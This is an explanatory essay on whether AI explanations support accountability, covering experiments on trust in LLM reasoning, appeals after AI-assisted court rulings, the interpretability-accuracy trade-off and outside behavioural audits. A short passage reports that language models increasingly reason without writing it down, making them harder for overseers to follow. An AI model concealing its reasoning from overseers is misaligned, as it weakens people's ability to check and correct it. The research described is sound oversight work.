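Language models can give reasons in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a highlighted word or a patch of an X-ray. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high school graduates with questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and there were 25 people in each of five groups. The third column below follows from the published figures, because half of the answers were wrong:

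| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| The model's full stated reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". In their results, however, the one-sided argument slightly improved participants' judgements overall, raising acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 5. The researchers also say that explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge.

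The last column matters most for accountability, and the one-sided argument did worst on that measure. Arguments on both sides did best, but each percentage is based on at most 100 judgements, so a five-point gap is about five answers. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar by also highlighting the words that supported the AI's second choice, but this did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

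The results look better when people can check the explanation against other evidence. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judged a model's verdicts on factual claims with the evidence documents at hand. Those who saw explanations did not rely on wrong verdicts more than those who saw none, and people often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and co-authors in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A loan officer can use the applicant's file as a source. If it shows that the missed payments belong to somebody with a different date of birth, she can reject the model's score even if its explanation sounds good.

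Warnings are another alternative. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested them in three experiments in which people classified tissue samples from fictional patients with the help of a biased AI. The warnings made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Like the message about surplus bathrooms, they gave people a reason to look harder at the case without explaining how the system worked.

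People who received explanations still missed many mistakes, and people without explanations caught nearly half of the wrong answers in the exam experiment. Explanations are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for noticing mistakes. Whether they help seems to depend mostly on what else people can look at.

### How far a short task resembles an investigation

Most of these participants had little time and little at stake. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds per review and earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they did very well. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement. No patient's treatment depended on the clinicians' answers.

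It is hard to say which way testing volunteers in short sessions biases the results. A doctor treating a patient may read an explanation more carefully than a volunteer does, but a loan officer on her fortieth file of the day may not read it at all. A 20-minute session also can't show how she would treat the system after a year of using it.

None of the experiments tested a forum in Bovens's sense. The participants decided whether to follow an AI, like the bank's loan officer. A regulator reviews the decision later, usually after a complaint, so she already suspects a mistake and has months to investigate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a regulator would use an explanation. But they are evidence against relying on the loan officer to catch the model's mistakes just because he has an explanation.

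### Whether fewer appeals are a good sign

Noticing a mistake does little to help the person affected unless she contests it. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group learned how the AI worked in general, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants gave all their answers on a seven-point scale.

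| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The announcement presents this as good news for courts because explanations increased people's trust and their sense that the process was fair. Intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale in every group, so people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing, but less strongly.

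A fall in appeals could mean that accountability has improved or that it has got worse. Suppose a court issues 1,000 AI-assisted rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. Without explanations, half of the losing parties appeal. Explanations then reduce the number of appeals from 500 to 400, which could happen in either of these ways:

| | Appeals against right rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Wrong rulings that stand |
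|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Explanations help people judge the ruling | 320 | 80 | 20 |
| Explanations only reassure people | 360 | 40 | 60 |

The court has less work in both the second and third rows. It corrects more of its mistakes in the second row, but in the third, ten more people are left with a wrong ruling. Researchers who measure only the intention to appeal cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

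Reassurance may account for much of the explanations' effect in the Dublin study. A general account of how an AI works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for an account of how the AI had reached its recommendation. Yet the general account contains nothing about a litigant's own case, so it can hardly show her whether the judge decided it correctly. The researchers also found that feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship. A court can show respect even when its letter is uninformative or its explanation is false.

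The same thing happens without AI. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than people who experienced an unfair one. This is a good reason for courts to be fair, but it also makes a drop in appeals weak evidence that people have understood the decision.

Metikoš and van Domselaar argue in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) that contesting a ruling also respects the dignity of the people involved, so appeals may serve a purpose beyond correcting mistakes. On that view, a litigant who understands the reasons for a ruling and decides not to appeal is no worse off, since the choice was hers. But if she gives up because a friendly but empty letter made her feel better, she has arguably lost something even if the ruling was correct, because the court got her to drop her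 objection without answering it.

To find out which of these is happening, researchers would have to know which rulings were wrong. A court could randomly decide which losing parties receive an explanation, which receive a polite letter with no information about the decision, and which receive neither. Independent judges who don't know what each party received could then review a sample of the rulings, including those that nobody appealed. The researchers could compare how many wrong rulings people in each group contested, whether their objections identified the actual mistake, and how many appeals succeeded. The study would have to count real appeals, because people can say they would appeal without facing the expense and deadlines of doing so.

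Little work of this kind exists. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) mapped 45 AI and data tools in use or in development in British administrative, civil and family justice, and found public evaluations of only a small minority.

### Who gets the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argued in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations might also lead people to blame the wrong party. A system that gives reasons can look like an agent in its own right, which draws attention away from the company that designed it. Explanations can also make it seem that the people subject to a decision had control over it, and a company could exploit this to make them scapegoats.

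The loan case shows how this could happen. If the bank tells the applicant that waiting a year after moving would have got her the loan, people can easily conclude that she applied too soon and forget that the bureau's penalty and the bank's cut-off also contributed to the refusal.

Clinicians face a similar risk. If a doctor followed a biased model, her hospital could say that she had seen the explanation and should have noticed the problem. But in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who were given explanations did not do significantly better when the model was biased than those who were not. An explanation could therefore make a doctor look more responsible for a mistake even if it did little to help her avoid it.

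The experimental evidence does not support all of these arguments about what might happen. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran three studies with 1,153 participants on how people react to harm caused by AI. Whether the system was explainable had no effect on how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. This is evidence against the idea that explanations shift blame onto users such as doctors or loan officers, at least when people judge hypothetical cases. It leaves open whether explanations shift blame onto the people a decision is about, such as loan applicants.

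Measuring how much people blame each party also does not show whether they blame the right one. To test that, researchers need cases in which they have decided in advance who is at fault. They could write two versions of a crash like the one in Tempe. In one, the manufacturer ignored test results showing that the car brakes too late. In the other, the manufacturer tested the car carefully and the safety operator switched off a warning. Half of the mock jurors would also get an explanation of what the software did. If the explanation helps jurors place responsibility, blame should differ more between the two versions among those who received it.

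## Comparisons of interpretable and black-box models

Even if explanations reliably helped reviewers and jurors, a bank could object that a model simple enough to explain would make more mistakes. If so, a bank required to use one would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. London also assumes that interpretability can reduce accuracy when arguing for putting accuracy first in medicine. Researchers can measure any loss of accuracy by training interpretable and black-box models on the same data and comparing their errors.

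### Where the claim came from

The trade-off claim is that the easier a model is for a person to follow, the less accurate it will be. The statistician Leo Breiman made an early and influential version of it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He compared decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions, with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, but the forests made fewer mistakes, by a margin that varied with the task. A single tree misclassified 12.4% of cases in a letter-recognition dataset and a forest 3.4%, while in a diabetes dataset the tree misclassified 25.3% and the forest 24.2%.

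In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a funding programme for explainable AI with a chart illustrating the claim that more accurate models are less explainable. The chart placed deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the opposite end, with other types of model in between. It had no units and did not refer to any dataset, so it did not provide evidence for the claim.

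Taken strictly, the claim that interpretable models are less accurate applies to every task, so a single task on which an interpretable model does just as well would refute it. A more cautious claim is that interpretable models do worse on average. The important question then is how much worse, and on which tasks.

### Why a simpler model can win

In one respect the claim is true by definition, because interpretable models are a subset of all models:

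lowest error among all models ≤ lowest error among interpretable models

But nobody has the best possible model. Developers have to choose one using limited data, and the error of the model they end up with has three parts:

error = what no model could avoid + what the restriction to certain models costs + what the shortage of data costs

Allowing more complex models reduces approximation error, which arises when no allowed model matches the true relationship. It usually increases estimation error, which arises from choosing a model using limited data, because a flexible model can fit more of the coincidences in that data.

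Suppose that 40% of all borrowers with both missed payments and a recent move default. A simple model adds a fixed amount of risk for each of these two factors, which it has learned from a huge number of other borrowers, and puts the risk at 37%. It will be 3 points too low however much data the credit bureau collects. A more flexible model estimates the risk only from borrowers with both factors. If there are 100 of them, its estimate will typically be off by about 5 points, because 35 or 45 could easily default by chance instead of 40. With 10,000, the error falls to about half a point. The simple model will typically be more accurate until the bureau has records of about 270 such borrowers.

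Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case against the trade-off. Her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* calls it "a myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Like Breiman before her, Rudin notes that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If there are enough of them, she argues, at least one is likely to be simple.

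Caraker and colleagues found that rankings were unstable when they retrained models, which is good evidence that many such models exist. It is less certain that one of them will be simple. A simple one is most plausible when the outcome depends heavily on things missing from the data, such as whether a borrower will lose her job, because even a complex model then can't do much better than a rough rule. It is least plausible for images, because a short list of rules about pixels is very unlikely to recognise a pedestrian.

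A good simple model can also take a long time to find. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested a method that searches for the best small decision tree instead of building one greedily, question by question. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but training took about a hundred times as long. The extra time matters little for a credit model that a bureau retrains a few times a year.

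### The asthma rule

Rudin also argues that developers who can read a model are more likely to notice and fix its faults. The standard example comes from Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked in the 1990s on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors hoped to treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

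Another team on the project had trained a model made of readable rules on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule matched the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home instead.

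The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have removed the asthma problem, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they worried about similar problems that nobody had noticed.

A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same treatment, so rating asthma patients as low-risk improved the model's score. Its measured accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what would happen once doctors acted on its predictions.

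In 2015 Caruana and several co-authors returned to the data, which covered about 14,000 patients, and applied a newer kind of interpretable model. It scored 0.858, slightly above a random forest (0.846) and another black-box model made of many trees (0.849). It also showed the effect of asthma as a separate term, which doctors could inspect and correct. For this task, the researchers no longer had to choose between an accurate model and one they could check.

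### Other early comparisons

In a 2018 study of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, the secret reoffending score in the *Loomis* case, with a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about 65% of the time, and the formula was right 67% of the time.

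Rudin's 2019 paper describes an even simpler model that did about as well. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found a mistake in his COMPAS answers, could have worked out in seconds whether a mistake changed the result of a model like this.

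COMPAS may be an unusually weak model to compare against, but Dressel and Farid also trained a more complex model on seven facts about each defendant, and it was right only 65% of the time. The available facts probably don't contain enough information for any model to do much better, and Rudin's argument is strongest in such cases.

Broader comparisons found a small loss of accuracy more often than none. In a 2011 comparison by Ulf Johansson and co-authors on 16 drug-discovery tasks, opaque models were generally more accurate than interpretable ones, but the difference was often limited. A few years before that study, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of the most complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020).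 Whether the remaining predictive power matters depends on the decision, and it would be worth a lot of money to a bank that makes millions of loans.

### The gap on tables today

Most lenders, courts and hospitals that score people use tables of data with one row per person and one column per fact. The leading interpretable model for such data is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which was developed from the model Caruana used in 2015. An EBM learns a separate curve for each input, adds up the results, and can include extra terms for certain pairs of inputs. The bureau's model in the loan example has this form, with an extra term for applicants who have both marks.

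*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven common machine learning models with seven that add up separate effects. After 68,500 runs on 20 datasets, it concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This refutes the claim that interpretable models always perform worse, but they could still perform worse on average.

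The choice of interpretable model can also matter. Billa and colleagues tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, such as a price, EBMs and a method that searches for short equations did best, and simple linear formulas were among the worst. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, EBMs had a slight lead, but the others had no stable order. Nothing Billa and colleagues measured about a dataset reliably predicted which model would do best on it, so a lender has to try several. A lender that compares only a linear formula with a black box may conclude that interpretability reduces accuracy when it has only picked a bad interpretable model.

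Unlike Billa and colleagues, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) included black boxes for comparison in their public benchmark, *TabArena*. They checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tables. They rank models with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on ten datasets for every one it loses.

*Foundation models for tables* have changed the ranking a great deal. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of artificial or real tables. A lender gives such a model its past borrowers' records along with a new application, and the model makes a prediction without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of 99 methods as of October 2026. The last column below shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset,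 averaged over all datasets, a measure defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026). The third column is calculated from the ratings.

| Model | Elo rating | Expected to beat the EBM on | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% of datasets | 4% |
| LightGBM (many trees combined) | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear formula | 988 | 18% | 34% |

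For years, tree ensembles such as LightGBM were the usual black-box models for tabular data, and they perform only slightly better than an explainable boosting machine (EBM). The foundation models have considerably widened the gap between black-box models and the EBM. The EBM in the table is also a tuned ensemble of several versions, which is harder to interpret than a single EBM.

The Elo ratings exaggerate the difference in one respect, because a narrow win counts the same as a large one. The gains in accuracy are more modest. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over combined trees at 2 to 4 percentage points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar difference on 49 datasets, where the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 and the combined-tree model XGBoost averaged 0.828.

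The advantage disappears on some of the data that matters most for accountability:

- In a test on heart disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for a combined-tree model and 0.8440 for a foundation model. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score about 88,000 people, and the foundation model took 19 minutes.
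- On two collections of hospital records, MIMIC and eICU, XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792 in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), while the newer foundation model TabPFN-3 scored only 0.792 and 0.759.

TabArena also splits each dataset at random into training and test records, so the two are alike. A lender, however, always has to predict the future from the past. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a benchmark in which some test records come from a later period or different groups than the training records. Kumo-Tabular's expected win rate against LightGBM, calculated from the ratings, is 82% on BeyondArena's yes-or-no tasks, compared with 95% on TabArena. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the lead shrinks under realistic conditions.

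Because the accuracy gap varies so much between datasets, an average is a poor guide to the gap at any one bank. A regulator can instead ask the bank to compare the models on its own past applicants. If a good EBM does as well as the bank's black box, the bank can't defend the black box on accuracy grounds. If the EBM is 3 points worse, the bank has a serious argument. The comparison shows how much accuracy, if any, the bank would lose by using an interpretable model, but not whether the bank can account for its refusals.

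### Making black boxes for tables easier to follow

Foundation models for tables may be easier to trace than other black boxes. They take past borrowers' records as input each time, so the bureau could delete one borrower's record and rerun the case without retraining the model. This makes the but-for test on training data fairly easy, whereas it is impractical for most large models.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model did about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. With it, the bureau could tell the applicant which past borrowers her score was based on and how much each one counted. It still could not tell her why the network treated those borrowers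 as similar to her, which is probably what she would dispute.

A black-box model can also help to train an interpretable model that can replace it. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small neural networks on three medical datasets, then searched for short lists of rules that gave the same answers as the networks. Sometimes the rules predicted actual outcomes better than the network they imitated, especially for unusual patients. Kodavanti and colleagues think this is because the rules keep the general patterns and drop the noise.

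The value of such rules to a forum depends on how a hospital uses them. If the hospital makes its decisions with the rules, they are a complete and faithful account of how it reached each result. If it keeps using the network and shows patients the rules, they are another post-hoc explanation and will be wrong wherever their results differ from the network's.

### Whether people understand the interpretable model

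All these comparisons assume that researchers can tell which models are interpretable. They usually decide by model type, so a linear formula counts as interpretable however long it is. Andrew Bell and co-authors tested this assumption in 2022 with data from two areas of public policy. They asked people to predict a model's output, pick out its most important input, and say how well they thought they understood it. Black boxes with explanations were about as understandable to these people as interpretable models. One possible reason is that extra information about a model confused them.

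Bell's result weakens both sides of the debate. If users don't understand the interpretable model any better than the black-box model, they gain nothing from a loss of accuracy. But helping ordinary users understand a model is only one purpose of interpretability. The specialists who noticed the asthma rule had time to study the model, and a regulator could hire such specialists too.

People also have to understand a model's inputs. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. That explanation is of little use, however simple the formula is. They asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about phone customers and one about smokers. From the ten most useful inputs, they then trained models on the five that people understood best. They report that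 the models remained accurate, but they have not yet tested whether the explanations help anyone.

Calling a model interpretable can be misleading if people can't interpret its inputs. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, trained models to sort medical devices into risk classes from 42,000 written descriptions. They report that logistic regression, a type of linear formula, was slightly less accurate than XGBoost but offered "clear interpretability". However, a neural network first converted each description into 768 numbers, and the formula used those numbers instead of the words. A manufacturer who was told that number 412 had put its device in the highest risk class would still not know what in the description led to that result.

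### Language models

For tasks like reading a medical record or holding a conversation, no interpretable model performs nearly as well as a large language model. The question is then how much capability the language model would lose if developers made it easier to follow.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all the connections set to zero to make them easier to interpret. The researchers could often trace a simple behaviour, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code, to a handful of parts. The parts responsible for a behaviour were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal ability, but the sparse model needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. Interpretable models lose at most a few points of accuracy on tabular data, whereas building a language model of the current size this way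 would take too much computing power to be feasible.

Another approach is to let the language model read the documents but not make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system from researchers at Stanford and other universities that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial:

1. A language model turns the trial's requirements into logical conditions, such as "the cancer is at stage IV" and "kidney function is above a certain level".
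2. It looks up each condition in the patient's record. If the record has no answer, it applies a policy chosen in advance, such as assuming that an untested kidney is normal, and marks the value as an assumption.
3. A logic program checks whether the values meet the conditions. This step is the decision.
4. A second program finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision.
5. The language model puts all this into words for the doctor.

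For a patient with stage III cancer and no kidney test, VERDICT would report that she is not eligible, that this result assumes normal kidney function, and that she would become eligible if her cancer reached stage IV. A doctor can check each item against the record.

The restriction did not reduce accuracy. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT scored 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best system that used only language scored 0.884. On a second set of cases with GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. Each comparison used the same language model for both systems, but neither model was close to the strongest available in 2026, so it remains open whether a much better model reasoning without the restriction would beat VERDICT.

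Systems that use only language models were much worse than VERDICT at giving reasons. The researchers altered patients' records to remove the reasons each system had given for rejecting the patient. If those reasons were real and complete, the system should then have accepted the patient. The best system did so in 65% of cases and the worst in 27%. A clinician judged only about 80% of the altered records valid, but that can't explain such low figures. VERDICT's reasons always match its decision, provided its language model has translated the documents correctly.

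The remaining mistakes come from that proviso. VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official answer in 59 of 363 cases. In 31 of them it filled in missing information differently from the official judges, and in 10 the language model misread a requirement. The patient records were also artificial and tidier than a real hospital's. Still, a forum could find each of these mistakes by reading the list of conditions, and then determine whether the fault lay in the translation or in the policy on missing tests, which a person chose.

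Like the Tempe car's software, VERDICT interprets evidence in a way that is hard to explain, but people can follow what it does with the result. The design suits decisions that follow written rules, such as eligibility for a trial or a welfare benefit. It is less suited to credit scoring, where nobody has written down what makes a borrower likely to repay.

Most language models give their reasons only in their stated reasoning, and advances in the models are making that record less complete. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining. If this continues, the advances that make models more capable will also make them harder to follow. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report suggests that this is already happening.

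### When extra errors are worth accepting

An interpretable model that makes more mistakes can still leave fewer people with a wrong decision if reviewers catch enough of them. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions. A black box is right 90% of the time and makes 1,000 errors. An interpretable model is right 89% of the time and makes 1,100. If reviewers catch a share *b* of the black box's errors and a share *r* of the interpretable model's, the interpretable model ends with fewer uncorrected errors when

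1,100 × (1 − r) < 1,000 × (1 − b)

If reviewers catch none of the black box's errors, they have to catch more than 100 of the interpretable model's 1,100, or 9.1%. The table also shows what happens if the interpretable model is 3 points less accurate and makes 1,300 errors:

| Share of the black box's errors caught | Share they must catch if the interpretable model is 89% accurate | Share they must catch if it is 87% accurate |
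|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 9.1% | over 23.1% |
| 10% | over 18.2% | over 30.8% |
| 30% | over 36.4% | over 46.2% |
| 50% | over 54.5% | over 61.5% |

With a gap of 1 point, reviewers need to catch only 5 to 9 percentage points more of the errors. Experiments give little reason to count on even that improvement, since people who could see a simple model's formula corrected its worst mistake slightly less than people who couldn't.

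Reviewers can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose that with the black box they catch 10% of the errors and overturn 1% of the right decisions. That leaves 990 people with a wrong result, 900 from uncaught errors and 90 from overturned right decisions. If the interpretable model makes reviewers confident enough to overturn 2% of its 8,900 right decisions, that adds 178 wrong results. They would then have to catch over 26% of its errors, rather than 18%, to leave fewer people with a wrong result than with the black box.

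A specialist can also read an interpretable model before anyone uses it, and may be able to remove a fault from every later decision. If 200 of the 1,100 errors come from one bad rule, like the one about asthma, and correcting it puts those cases right, 900 errors remain before anybody reviews a case. The black box may well contain the same rule. Its developer could discover that by altering the asthma entry and seeing whether the prediction changes, but only if somebody thought to test asthma.

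## The machine behaviour agenda and studies of AI systems from outside

A *behavioural audit* involves varying a system's inputs from outside and comparing the outputs. Altering the asthma entry to see whether a model's prediction changes is a simple example. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a science built on such observation. Its 23 authors include computer scientists, economists, psychologists and a specialist in collective animal behaviour. The paper calls for researchers to study AI systems partly as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in the environments where they operate. It counts any algorithm that makes decisions as an "AI agent", so the agenda covers credit scores as well as self-driving cars.

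### Why builders should not be the only observers

Rahwan and colleagues begin by noting how common algorithms have become. Algorithms rank news, set prices, trade shares, send police patrols to particular streets and decide who gets a loan.

Algorithms are often black boxes, even to their developers. Someone with an algorithm's source code may still be unable to predict what it will do once it interacts with people and other systems.

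The last motive is that the effects of algorithms on society are hard to predict. A false news story may do much more harm when it spreads through a social network than when it reaches only a few people. An algorithm can also change the environment it operates in. If people learn that moving house lowers their credit score, some may turn down jobs in other cities, and measuring the score's accuracy would not reveal this.

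In 2019, most of the people studying an AI system had also built it. They tended to measure whether it did its intended job, usually with a benchmark, a standard test on which developers compete. Rahwan and colleagues wanted a wider range of measurements and methods from the behavioural sciences, including randomised experiments, statistics on whole populations and careful inference from observation. Engineers rarely have formal training in these methods, and behavioural scientists often can't judge the engineering, so the agenda needs both groups.

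The paper is about science, but an accountability forum is in the same position as these outside observers. A regulator, for example, did not build the bureau's model and can't assume that the bureau has measured what she wants to know.

### Tinbergen's four questions

Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding the study of animal behaviour, proposed that a full account of a behaviour answers four questions. Rahwan and colleagues adapted them to machines. The table applies them to the refused loan, with some invented history for the last two rows:

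| Question | About an animal | About the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers the behaviour, and how does the body produce it? | Missed payments and a recent move together take 60 points off the score |
| Development | How did this individual acquire it? | The model learned the extra 20-point penalty from past borrowers' records |
| Function | How does it help the animal survive and reproduce? | The penalty reduces banks' losses, so they keep buying the score |
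| Evolution | How did it arise over the history of the species? | The bureau adapted an older model, from a time when lenders often lost track of borrowers who moved |

The explainability debate is mostly about mechanism, and tracing an output to training data is about development. Rahwan and colleagues thought that researchers had neglected function and evolution. Questions about these are useful to a forum because the answers involve organisations and their incentives. For example, a self-driving car that does not put its own passengers first may sell badly unless regulators step in, and even a perfect explanation of why the car swerved would not include that commercial pressure.

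In the loan case, suppose a regulator persuades the bureau to drop the extra penalty. If the penalty reduces losses, banks may switch to a rival bureau that still uses it, so the regulator would have to require every bureau to drop it. She could not have worked this out from the applicant's file.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with animals has limits. Algorithms have designers with goals, and a company can copy a change in one car's software to millions of other cars overnight, whether the change is a mistake or an improvement.

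### Three scales and two kinds of comparison

Researchers can ask these questions about a single machine, a collection of machines, or a mixture of machines and people. Problems that arise in larger groups may not be visible in any single machine. In a flash crash, for example, share prices collapse within minutes because trading programs react to one another, although each program may be working as its owner intended.

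For studies of single machines, Rahwan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison. A *within-machine* comparison tests one system under different conditions, such as running the applicant's file with and without the recent move. A *between-machine* comparison tests different systems under the same condition, such as sending the same file to three credit bureaus. If only one bureau penalises the combination of marks heavily, it will find it harder to argue that the data required such a heavy penalty.

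### Machines as actors

Rahwan and colleagues call machines "a class of actors" in *Machine behaviour*, but they explicitly reject the idea that this excuses the machines' owners. Studying a machine's behaviour does not imply that it has independent agency or bears moral responsibility. When a dog bites someone, people hold the owner responsible, but it is still worth studying when dogs bite.

The comparison is even more apt than they make it. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner's liability for a bite often depended on whether he knew that the dog was dangerous, and an earlier bite was good evidence that he did. A published audit can serve as similar evidence against a developer, who can no longer say that the problem was unforeseeable. Audits can also narrow Matthias's responsibility gap by making learning machines more predictable.

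Some critics think it is harmful to describe AI as autonomous. In 2017 the philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio warned that this causes "sociotechnical blindness", in which people overlook those who design and deploy the systems. Saying that an algorithm discriminated, for example, makes it easy to forget that somebody chose what it should predict.

The risk of treating machines as actors is a good reason to choose words carefully, but a weak objection to the method. A mechanic can test how a car brakes on a wet road without regarding the car as an actor. Rahwan and colleagues warn against treating machines too much like people or animals. They also accept that a system's behaviour can't be fully separated from its training data, so they recommend testing it in many environments.

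### What researchers may do now

In 2019, studying AI systems from outside could get researchers into legal trouble. To test a website for discrimination, they may have to create fake profiles, which many sites forbid in their terms of service. Rahwan and colleagues said it was unclear whether breaking these terms could bring civil or criminal penalties under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. They also worried that companies would sue over reputational damage, and that experiments on live platforms could harm ordinary users.

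The risk of prosecution in the US has fallen since. One of the 23 authors, Alan Mislove, had sued the government with other researchers because they wanted to test job sites with fake profiles. In March 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a consumer site's terms of service in this way was not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court interpreted the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A year later the Justice Department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites was not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

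Companies can still make outside studies difficult. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data interface in 2023 and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had reported on hate speech there. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024. That year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow public posts.

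The EU has gone further by giving researchers a right to data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to use the Digital Services Act to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. But the Act does not give researchers the same right to data from credit bureaus or companies that sell software to hospitals.

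Language models are easier to test in one respect, because anyone can send questions to most of the leading ones for a small fee, but their developers can suspend people whose tests break the terms of service. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose who receives it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. By industry estimates, companies apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the US each year.

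Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same help.

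They also estimated how many people this affected. In a simulation, they repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

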